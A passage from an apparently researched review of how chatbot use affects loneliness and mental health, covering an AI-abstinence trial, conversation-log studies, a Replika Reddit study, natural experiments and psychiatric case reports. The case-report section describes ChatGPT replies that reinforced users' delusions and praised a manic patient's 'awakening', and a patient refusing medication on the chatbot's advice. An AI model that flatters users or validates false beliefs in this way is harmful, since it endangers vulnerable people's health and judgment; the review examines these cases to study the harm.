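where $\phi(1.10)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. The effect on loneliness could therefore be anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.02 SD. Dropout could explain the whole result only if the extra people who stayed were almost exactly the ones who improved most. That is unlikely, but a much weaker pattern would be enough to make the result nonsignificant.

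### People who broke the rules

About 81% of those who finished in the two-week group kept to the full break, and 92% of those in the one-day group kept to their single day. Comparing only the people who complied would be a mistake, because someone with a deadline might be both more likely to open ChatGPT and less likely to see friends. Removing such people from one group would make the groups different again.

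A better method is to keep everyone and scale up the effect. If a break helps only people who take it, then

$$\text{effect of the break} = \frac{\text{effect of being assigned the break}}{\text{difference in how much the groups abstained}}$$

Allcott and colleagues measured abstention by how far each person's Facebook use fell below the control group's average. Being assigned to take a break reduced use by about 87% on this measure, so their estimate of 0.060 SD for a complete break corresponds to about 0.052 SD for being assigned one.

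In the AI trial, the largest plausible adjustment for rule-breaking would raise the effect on loneliness from 0.10 to about 0.12 SD. Even that is probably too much, because someone who gave in on day 12 had still gone 11 days without AI. Hidden rule-breaking is harder to adjust for. The extension could detect a ChatGPT message sent from a phone, but the researchers would know that a participant had used the Claude or Gemini app only if the participant admitted it, and admitting it could have cost the participant $80.

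### Expectations and money

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and those who gave it up for longer might have expected to benefit more. Zhao and colleagues hoped that giving everyone some kind of break would make the purpose of the study harder to guess. The pattern of results also makes it less likely that participants were simply trying to please the researchers, because people who wanted to report a benefit would probably have said they felt happier too.

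The follow-up survey gives some reason to doubt the benefit, though. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending much less time using AI than the one-day group did (−0.43 SD). But ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes. The estimates from these records were imprecise and left out other assistants, so the two-week group may really have cut back. Or they may have reported less use because they felt that, after two weeks without AI, they ought to be using it less. If a similar feeling affected their answers about friends and loneliness, the trial overestimated the benefit.

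The difference in pay could also affect the results, since someone expecting $80 might be more willing to go out for dinner than someone expecting $5.71. The Facebook and Instagram trial had the same weakness, with payments of $150 and $25.

An OpenAI grant helped pay participants. Zhao and colleagues say they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that OpenAI had no role in the research. OpenAI would also probably not want a finding that people are less lonely without ChatGPT.

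### A trial planned to detect a larger effect

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found, but surveying people repeatedly made the trial more precise than planned. The 95% interval for the effect on loneliness during the break runs from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD.

The greater risk is that the trial overestimated the effect. With an interval that wide, any estimate smaller than about 0.09 SD would have been nonsignificant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, the trial had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant result, and any such result would overestimate the effect by at least three-quarters. The estimates for social media shrank when researchers ran a much larger trial, and the same could happen here.

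The result also depends on the choice of analysis. The team had registered a plan to compare loneliness at the end of the break, adjusting for loneliness at the start. For the main result, they instead used a model that included all five surveys, and they added demographic traits. They disclose these changes and report that a version of the original analysis, weighted to account for dropout, gave estimates similar in size and direction, and that leaving out the demographic traits made little difference.

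Using all the surveys is sensible because averaging them reduces noise. But two estimates of similar size can differ in certainty. The team used the simpler kind of model for the follow-up survey, where the interval for loneliness extended about 0.13 SD either way. If the end-of-break analysis was about that precise, an effect of 0.10 SD would not have been significant.

They also did not correct the main loneliness result for multiple tests, because they had registered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses. This is defensible, but a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across just those two would have required a p-value below 0.025 for loneliness, and it was 0.028. The increases in social support and in-person interactions remained significant after correction, as did the lower loneliness at follow-up. The evidence for an effect is therefore several modest results that agree with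 one another but are not fully independent, since they come from the same people.

### Only people who would take the money

Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users who answered the screening questions, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who refused may include people who need AI for work and people who are attached to a chatbot. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes users who felt anxious or upset when they tried to quit, including one who kept deleting and reinstalling the app. Two weeks without a chatbot might help such people more than it helped Zhao's participants, or it might leave them in distress with no one to turn to.

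Allcott and colleagues had an even more selective sample, since fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed the study. They gave some participants more weight so that the sample would resemble the platforms' users in race, political party, education and several measures of platform use. Weighting can't correct for traits that weren't recorded, such as how hard a person would find it to quit.

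### Why account age mattered and daily minutes did not

People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break. Loneliness fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (SD) among people whose accounts were one SD older than average, and hardly changed among people whose accounts were one SD newer than average. These estimates are right only if the researchers measured account age in SDs, as they did their outcomes. The number of minutes a day people spent using AI made no detectable difference.

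Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so losing it changes more of their day. Time spent with AI may be a poor measure of how much social contact it displaces, which may depend more on the role it takes over. A programmer who spends three hours a day coding with ChatGPT may not be replacing any conversations, while someone who spends fifteen minutes asking for a recipe, a gift idea and help with a dripping tap may be replacing three.

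There are more mundane explanations. People chose when to join ChatGPT, and early users may differ in their jobs or in how many colleagues they have nearby to ask. People also estimated their own daily minutes, and errors in those estimates would hide a real pattern. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two results is also not significant (p = 0.09). The interval for daily minutes extended about 0.09 SD either way, so minutes could matter nearly as much as account age appeared to.

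### What people did instead

The team ran exploratory mediation analyses to find out why loneliness fell, using people's social lives one week into the break and their loneliness at the end. The indirect effect through time spent socializing was −0.025 SD (interval −0.057 to −0.001), about a quarter of the break's effect on loneliness. The indirect effect through satisfaction with social interactions was −0.054 SD (−0.104 to −0.010), about half of the break's effect. The two can't be added together, because they come from separate models and people who enjoy company more probably also seek more of it.

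This is better evidence of displacement than the year-long Character.AI cohort, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the long break and measured socializing before the final loneliness score. But they didn't randomize how much people socialized. A woman who happened to make a friend in the first week would be more satisfied with her social life and less lonely at the end, whether or not she used ChatGPT. Satisfaction with one's social life is also so close to the opposite of loneliness that it doesn't explain much.

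When asked in writing how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of respondents in the two-week group described an improvement, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed interactions. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Yet only about 20 people (7.7%) explicitly mentioned turning to someone for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5% felt more present in conversations. A break from any absorbing technology might produce those last two benefits.

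It is also unclear why loneliness stayed lower after people could use AI again. If they really cut back, the continuing benefit fits displacement well. But the records can't rule out that they went back to using ChatGPT as much as before. In that case, people can evidently use it that much without losing the extra contact, and the break may have helped mainly by prompting them to get back in touch.

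### Quitting is not the reverse of starting

The effect of adopting AI is the difference between how someone fares as a user and how they would have fared if they had never started. The effect of withdrawal is the difference between how they fare after stopping and how they would have fared as a continuing user. Adding the two gives

$$(Y_{\text{user}} - Y_{\text{never}}) + (Y_{\text{stopped}} - Y_{\text{user}}) = Y_{\text{stopped}} - Y_{\text{never}}$$

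so the effects are mirror images only if a person who has stopped is in the same state as one who never started.

Suppose a man would score 2.0 on the loneliness scale if he had never used AI, but scores 2.2 after three years in which he has gradually stopped asking friends for advice. During a two-week break he starts talking to colleagues again and drops to 2.1, but he doesn't get his old friendships back. The trial would find only half of the harm. A trial can also overstate the harm. AI may have done nothing to another user's social life, but being banned from ChatGPT for two weeks gives her something to talk about at lunch. The trial would find a benefit of quitting even though starting had done no harm.

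There is some evidence that people who stop using AI assistants differ from people who never started. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes experiments in which people solved problems with an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a four-day diary study of what this can be like at work, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models and record each moment they wanted one. Participants described frustration and nervousness, and some postponed tasks until the study was over or worked overtime. Several had come to see asking another person for help as a burden on that person. Without AI, some of them asked anyway, and two found the human help more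 useful. The study shows that withdrawal can bring stress and more human contact at once, though with ten people and no control group it can't show how common these reactions are. This might help explain why Zhao's participants became less lonely without becoming detectably happier.

Facebook is one of the few technologies for which researchers have estimated the effects of both getting it and giving it up. Allcott and colleagues cite a quasi-experiment based on the platform's arrival at different colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. The 0.060 SD improvement from giving it up in 2020 is fairly close, but the early version had no news feed and the people studied were different, so the match may be a coincidence.

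For AI, the closest counterpart is a trial by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), registered as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. They assigned people to have daily personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone, and spent less time in person with friends and family. This is consistent with Zhao's trial but not with most of the other trials that assigned chatbot use. However, this trial added personal conversations, while Zhao and colleagues took away mostly practical ones. And because the control group had no substitute activity, the harm could have come from dwelling on personal matters every day, with or without a chatbot.

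Both kinds of trial also change each participant's behavior while the people around them carry on as before. A participant who gives up ChatGPT and asks a coworker for help may be told to ask ChatGPT. If a whole office gave it up, people might help each other more, or might be too busy catching up on work.

### What a replication should change

The next trial should be larger. It would need about 2,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the Facebook result, if it were otherwise as precise as Zhao's. The researchers should register as their main analysis the model that uses every survey, and say in advance how they will correct for multiple tests.

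Researchers should also change the comparison group. They could pay one group $80 to give up AI for two weeks, and another $80 to give up something else they use every day for the same period, such as a favorite game or online shopping. Because both groups would be similarly inconvenienced, their dropout rates and expectations should be more alike. If the AI group still became less lonely than the other group, it would be much less likely that the improvement came simply from taking a break.

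Blocking only some uses would help show which ones matter. One group could lose practical help but keep personal conversation, and another the reverse. University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a related design in which participants go from normal use to a block they can bypass, then a complete block, then normal use again, over about two weeks. The study concerns thinking, productivity, stress and fatigue, and appears to have no group that keeps access throughout. A larger trial could still use a block that people can bypass to find out which requests they are least willing to take elsewhere.

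Researchers could learn about people who refuse $40 a week by offering randomly chosen amounts, such as $20, $40 or $100. If the break affected people who needed more money to join differently, researchers should be wary of applying the result to those who would refuse any offer. People who rely on a companion chatbot would need more care, perhaps with a gradual reduction and a clinician on call. People's own accounts of how they spent the time they saved may be inaccurate, so a replication should record calls, messages and time on other apps on participants' phones, and also ask participants how much company they had.

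## What conversation logs, online posts and product changes reveal

A company that runs a chatbot already has much of the information that researchers struggle to collect. It can look up how many messages a person sent, when they sent them, which version of the chatbot they used, and whether they came back the next month. Its records cover millions of people, including heavy users who might never volunteer for a study that required two weeks without a chatbot. But the records only cover what happens in the app, so they can't show whether someone phoned a friend or lay awake afterward.

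### Three million ChatGPT conversations

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the first large study based on such records, alongside the trial by Fang and colleagues. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

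Power users showed more of every cue, in some cases more than twice as much, but emotional use was rare even among them. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. For most cues, most of these users showed the cue in almost none of their conversations. It appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few users it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

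The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where the voice feature had launched.

Emotional cues held steady or declined over the study for most power users but increased for a small number. The declines may be regression to the mean, because people entered the power-user group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. Phang and colleagues say they know too little about users' lives to tell whether the increases came from the chatbot or from outside events.

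The researchers' best evidence about cause comes from comparing the logs with the trial. In ordinary use, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. When they randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. They concluded that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice, a pattern that someone with only the logs could easily have mistaken for an effect of voice.

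### How a language model labels a conversation

Nobody at OpenAI read the three million conversations. A language model labeled them by answering a fixed set of 25 questions, in two stages.

The software first discards conversations that aren't in English. The model then answers five broad questions about each remaining conversation: whether it suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence on the chatbot. If the answer to a broad question is yes, the model also answers the narrower questions linked to it. Twelve of the narrower questions concern the user's messages (does the user express affection?), six concern the chatbot's (does it use a pet name such as "honey"?), and two concern an exchange between them. The researchers then calculate the share of each person's conversations that received each label. Skipping the narrower questions saves a lot of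 computing, but a conversation that the model misses in the first stage can't receive the narrower labels.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of example conversations. They also compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues. This suggests the labels capture real differences between groups of users. It doesn't show how often the classifiers mislabel individual conversations, which matters a lot when the cue is rare.

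Suppose 1% of conversations really express dependence. The model catches 90% of them and wrongly labels 2% of the others. The share of labeled conversations that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.31$$

so more than two-thirds of the labels are mistakes, and the company would report a rate of 2.9% when the truth is 1%. Errors matter even more for rarer signs, such as those behind OpenAI's estimates of how many users may be psychotic or suicidal.

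Sentiment labels that are accurate on one kind of text may not be accurate on another. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic tested its labels partly on film reviews and got 92.4% of them right, after counting "neutral" answers as positive. Film reviewers try to make their opinion obvious, whereas a man asking how to get his name off a lease after a breakup may give no sign of how he feels.

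The wording of a question can also produce a false finding. Anthropic later let outside researchers use its labeling system. Its guidance for them, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. In its example, a model asked about users' attitudes to running treats a request for book recommendations as evidence that the user dislikes running. Anthropic removed a whole set of labels from a University of Oxford project because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

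Estimates depend just as much on definitions. Anthropic's 2025 study found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional and less than 0.1% involved romantic or sexual role-play, according to the summary *Claude for Affective Use*. In a 2026 study of a million conversations, Anthropic classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance. That category includes people asking what to do about their health, whom the first study may not have counted, so the two figures don't show that intimate use doubled in a year.

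### Why an emotional cue is not a symptom

Even perfect labels would describe only the text of conversations. A woman who writes "nobody would notice if I left" may be drafting a song, while a severely depressed man may use ChatGPT only for spreadsheets. A chatbot that invites people to confide could make emotional cues more common without worsening anyone's mental health. Some cues aren't about the user, since a chatbot designed to be affectionate will use more pet names with everyone.

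Associations within a conversation are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Oxford team found users were more positive when Claude was warmer. Claude's warmth could have improved their mood, or Claude could have been responding to users who were already cheerful.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might severely undermine someone's own judgment. It found this potential in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Users tended to rate these conversations favorably. Neither their ratings nor the study's measure of potential harm shows how many of them later made a decision they regretted.

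### Usage records joined to a wellbeing survey

Companies can learn more by asking users how they are and linking the answers to those users' records. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) did this with about 2,000 Claude users. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 2,192 people answered a survey in March and 624 answered again in September.

On Claude.ai, minutes of use, days of use and number of conversations were almost uncorrelated with life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or how capable people felt. If the comparison included all 2,192 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero would extend only about 0.04 either way. Because usage was taken from records, poor memory can't explain this result, but the records leave out other companies' chatbots.

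People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit did better on all four measures. The strongest correlation was 0.36, with self-knowledge. Anthropic emphasizes this result, but people reported both their AI use and their wellbeing in the same questionnaire. A person who feels in control of their life will probably also report feeling in control of their AI use, and someone who is depressed may judge both their life and their AI use harshly. Anthropic also wrote its own wellbeing questions, and Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, pointed out that it could easily have used validated ones.

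Over the six months, the only score that clearly fell was how capable people felt, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found that increased use of Claude didn't explain the fall. Many young people start a new job or course in September, which may have contributed. The study had no comparison group and only 28% of people returned, so the fall is mainly a reason to study the question again. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, adds that relationship scores didn't change significantly, although 7% had turned to AI instead of asking someone for help. A similar share of Zhao's participants turned to people during their break for something they would otherwise have sought from AI.

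### Two years of Reddit posts

Company records begin when someone opens an account, so they can't show what the person was like before, but social media posts sometimes can. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, led by Yunhao Yuan of Aalto University, tracked Replika users' Reddit posts from a year before they first posted in a Replika forum to a year after.

The researchers identified 3,451 users by searching for phrases such as "my Replika". They compared these users with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who posted about films or cute animals but never about AI. The last group had no starting date, so the researchers gave each person in it a made-up one.

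They then estimated each person's propensity score, the chance of being a Replika user given how often that person posted, which words they used, and how many of their posts suggested depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They divided the scores into 100 bands and compared people only within the same band. After they dropped extreme scores and bands with too few people, 1,984 Replika users remained.

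Matching makes the groups similar at the start, and a second step, difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences that the matching missed. It subtracts the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change:

$$(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

The table shows the results, which appear to be percentage points of a person's posts.

| Posts suggesting | Against users of ChatGPT and similar forums | Against users of voice assistant forums | Against people who didn't post about AI |
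|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Nearly every estimate points toward more distress, regardless of the comparison group. The paper also reports 63% to 106% more loneliness language among Replika users than among matched users. A relative difference that large can amount to only half a percentage point if very few posts suggested loneliness to begin with.

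The abstract also describes "greater grief expression." This phrase refers to a measure of how pleasant and intense people's grief-related words are, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean people wrote about grief more often.

### What the matching could not remove

The biggest problem is that people may start using chatbots when they are already struggling, as interviews in the same study suggest. The team spoke to 18 Americans who used companion chatbots, and many had started during a lonely period, while working remotely, or when they had no one else to turn to. One man had lost his girlfriend and gave his chatbot the persona of a celebrity who reminded him of her. If he had been in the Reddit sample, his posts would probably have become sadder after he found Replika, but that would probably have happened without it too.

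Matching people on a year of earlier posts would barely reflect such a loss. Suppose 2% of a man's posts suggest loneliness for eleven months, then 14% do in the month after a death. His average for the year is 3%, so the method would pair him with someone whose rate stays around 3% all year. The researchers checked that the groups had been changing in parallel beforehand, but that check could also miss a death in the week before someone's first Replika post. They acknowledge that the method can't fully account for outside events.

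The starting date is also the day someone first posted about Replika, which may be months after they began using it. And if the analysis included posts in the Replika forums, some of the change is a change of subject. Nobody in the Replika group had posted there before the starting date, and afterward they were writing in places where people discuss love, loneliness and loss. The software that labeled posts as lonely was trained on posts from a forum for lonely people, so it might label posts as lonely because they use that vocabulary.

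After matching, the groups still differed by up to 0.23 SD on some traits. This was within the researchers' limit of 0.25 SD, a common threshold, but most effects that chatbot trials look for are smaller than 0.25 SD.

The interviews are more useful for describing how the relationship develops. People tended to begin out of curiosity, then gave the chatbot a name or personality, and some came to dread losing it. They valued a listener that was always available and never judged them. Some practiced social situations with it, while others withdrew from people. The researchers recruited in communities such as r/ILoveMyReplika, so they were unlikely to interview people who got bored with a companion or quit because it was hurting them.

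### When a chatbot suddenly changes or disappears

Matching works poorly because people choose when to start using a chatbot. In a natural experiment, something outside their control changes their use. For example, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in late 2025. Outages also interrupt use for a few hours at a time.

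Such an event identifies the effect of chatbot use only under fairly strict conditions:

- It must really reduce use. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output dropped for about two days after the ban and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block.
- Its timing must have nothing to do with how users were faring. A company that withdraws a feature because users are in distress fails this test.
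- The affected people must otherwise have changed in the same way as the comparison group, such as ChatGPT users in Spain.
- It must affect wellbeing only through chatbot use. An outage that makes someone miss a deadline doesn't tell us about companionship.

Researchers also need to be measuring wellbeing when the event happens, which is hardest for outages. If 2% of people would have had a personal conversation during a three-hour outage, and missing it worsened their mood by 0.5 standard deviations, average mood would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. A survey would need about 157,000 people with access and the same number without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. With usage records, researchers could study only people who regularly chat at that hour, and a few hundred might be enough.

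Age limits offer a better opportunity. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lose access, with 18-year-olds, who keep it. Other things change at 18, such as leaving school, so they would need to check how much the gap between the two ages grew after the rule began:

$$(Y_{17} - Y_{18})_{\text{after}} - (Y_{17} - Y_{18})_{\text{before}}$$

This would fail if many 17-year-olds lied about their age or moved to another app, and the answer would apply only to people close to 18.

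### Losing a chatbot is different from having used one

The best-known completed study of such a change examined Replika's removal of erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt their companion had become someone else mourned it and valued the new version less. The Reddit study collected forum posts from January 2023 onward, so some people may have first posted about Replika because they were upset about this change. If so, the study would have attributed some of the distress of losing a companion to companion use itself.

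These effects can run in opposite directions. Suppose an app has made a man somewhat lonelier over two years, and then it shuts down. In the first week he is grieving, and his loneliness is 0.5 SD higher than if the app had stayed open. Six months later the grief has faded, he has started seeing an old friend again, and his loneliness is 0.1 SD lower than it would have been with the app. A researcher who surveyed him only in the first week would wrongly think the app had been protecting him from loneliness.

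Zhao and colleagues studied a gentler withdrawal than an overnight shutdown, since their participants had agreed to it, were paid and knew when it would end. Their result therefore doesn't show that a company can safely shut down a companion app. Grief after a shutdown also doesn't show that people would have been better off never using the app. To separate the effect of losing the app from the effect of using it, researchers would need to measure people before the loss and for months afterward.

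### Experiments that companies could run on their own products

Technology companies routinely give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare how much each group uses it. They could also ask some of those users, with their consent, to complete a monthly loneliness questionnaire.

A company would need about 9,000 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 SD, if starting scores explain as much of the variation as they did in Fang's trial. That difference is smaller than any effect an academic trial could find. The two groups would total 18,000 people, a tiny fraction of a billion users, and the company could follow them for a year while they used the chatbot for whatever they liked.

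Some changes that companies already make are worth testing this way. Anthropic trained newer models using its research on personal guidance, including where Claude was too quick to validate people. If it had first released a less flattering version to a random half of a consenting panel, the surveys could have shown whether those people were better off. When a company retires a model, it could randomly give some users two weeks' notice and others three months' to learn how much harm the suddenness causes.

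Like Kirk's trial, comparisons between versions can't show whether using either version is better than not using the chatbot. No company will cut off customers at random, but it could offer a random group a feature that helps them use the chatbot less. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature for reflecting on one's use of Claude. If a feature like that reduced use among people who received it first, researchers could compare the mental health of everyone who was offered it with that of everyone who wasn't, then scale up the difference as in a deactivation trial. The scaled estimate would be wrong if the reflection itself made people happier.

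The surveys would have to reach people who stop using the chatbot, since the logs don't show whether someone quit in distress or because they made friends. Consent is also essential. Facebook drew fierce criticism in 2014 for an experiment that altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds without asking them. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. People who agree will differ from those who don't, but the comparison among those who agree is still fair because the company assigns versions after they agree.

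### Who gets to see the records

Most of these studies depend on a company being willing to examine its own product and publish the result. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate" what companies report. Like the developers of treatment chatbots, these companies choose which questions to study and which results to publish.

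Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers partly fixed this. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but it kept the right to review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic staff still ran the analysis and decided which results to hand over. Excluding the faulty Oxford set, they removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories in each study.

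No outside researcher saw a conversation, and specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But researchers who can't read the conversations can't easily catch bad labels. They could test their questions only on a public collection of chats, where use is more casual and creative than among Claude users, and some questions that worked there failed on the real data. Each study also drew a fresh sample of conversations, so nobody could follow the same person from one month to the next, which restricts research on mental health more seriously than the redactions do.

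Other researchers get conversations directly from users instead of from the companies. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collected a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 Americans who agreed to share them. Health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten, and its share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 a.m. Worried people may be awake at that hour, or people may ask fewer questions about work then. Since the researchers have each person's conversations over many months, they could ask the same people about their sleep and mood. The AI Observatory, which Reuel helps lead, pools 24,521 conversations from 5,000 consenting users of 52 models. It covers more products, but an average of five conversations per person is too few to show whether anyone changed.

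Researchers' legal rights to company data are patchy. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with approved researchers who study risks to the public, including risks to mental wellbeing. This requirement applies only to services the European Commission has designated, and a chatbot doesn't count as a platform or search engine just because it has many users. In the United States, researchers mostly depend on what companies agree to share or what users donate.

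In a workable arrangement, users could consent to having their chat records linked with regular wellbeing surveys, and a university or public body would hold the combined data. Approved researchers could analyse it inside a secure system and take away only totals, as they already do with medical records in several countries. The company would supply usage figures and the dates of every model change, but would have no say over the research questions or when results are published. Some users would still refuse to share their most private conversations with anyone outside the company, but many analyses wouldn't need the text of conversations. Message counts, times of day and model versions are enough to study an outage or a change of model.

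## Case reports and the problem of rare, severe harm

Some people have become seriously ill while talking to a chatbot for hours a day, and families have blamed chatbots for suicides. Most cases in medical journals involve psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with hallucinations or delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them). Mania is a period of extreme energy and elation in which people sleep very little and may also have delusions.

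Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to the university's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. His term is better because it doesn't assume a cause. As *The Parallel Consultation* points out, it describes a pattern and isn't an established diagnosis.

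### Three patients

Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describe a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually began asking it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he didn't use drugs. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

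*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother had died three years earlier. She first used ChatGPT after a long stretch on call with too little sleep, and asked it whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself. After another sleepless night with the chatbot, she entered a psychiatric hospital convinced that she could communicate with him. She recovered, but relapsed three months later.

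The third patient was a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept about five hours over six nights. Shah and Morrin (2026), who reported the case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had access to one of his conversations with ChatGPT. Some replies were sensible, such as advice to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Others praised his "awakening"; one read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his mania. But he also refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason, so that harm is easier to trace to ChatGPT than the mania is.

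In some cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. Other cases have a possible physical cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested to her over three months that she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her to hospital, she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of an illness affecting the brain.

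### What families and lawsuits add

Since 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, has heard from many chatbot users and especially their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Relatives can often date a change in behavior better than the patient. But if they find thousands of chatbot messages on the patient's phone, they may blame the chatbot because they don't know the patient was also taking drugs.

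In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven new lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide, as Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues recount. A complaint gives one side's version, and lawyers choose clients with damaging transcripts, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common such harm is. A court can still produce evidence that researchers rarely get, because it can order a company to hand over complete conversations and internal safety tests, and require relatives and doctors to testify about earlier illness. A settlement would provide much less evidence, because companies settle for many reasons.

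Press accounts have similar limits. Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, summarizes a newspaper report about a 56-year-old Connecticut man who suspected he was being watched. ChatGPT agreed with him. He had previously misused alcohol and attempted suicide. Augustin writes that American media reports confirm that chatbots can worsen delusions in vulnerable people, but without a comparison, such reports can only make this more plausible.

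Many clinicians share the concern. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,242 American psychologists, of whom 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviors or dysfunctional beliefs, and about 89% thought they might inadvertently encourage self-harm. These are opinions about what could happen, so we can't use them to estimate how many patients have been harmed.

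### Searching hospital records

To find cases, Østergaard's group searched the records of the psychiatric service for Central Denmark, a region of about 1.4 million people, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The search covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that notes on 126 patients contained at least one of the search terms. Two researchers read those notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Eleven had delusions that the chatbot may have worsened, six had suicidal thoughts or had asked about self-harm, and five had used a chatbot in ways that reinforced an eating disorder.

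The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this percentage doesn't measure the rate of harm. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so they would have missed many users, and they were probably more likely to record use that worried them. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also accepts that part of the increase over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff, and the researchers emphasize that they haven't shown a direct causal relationship.

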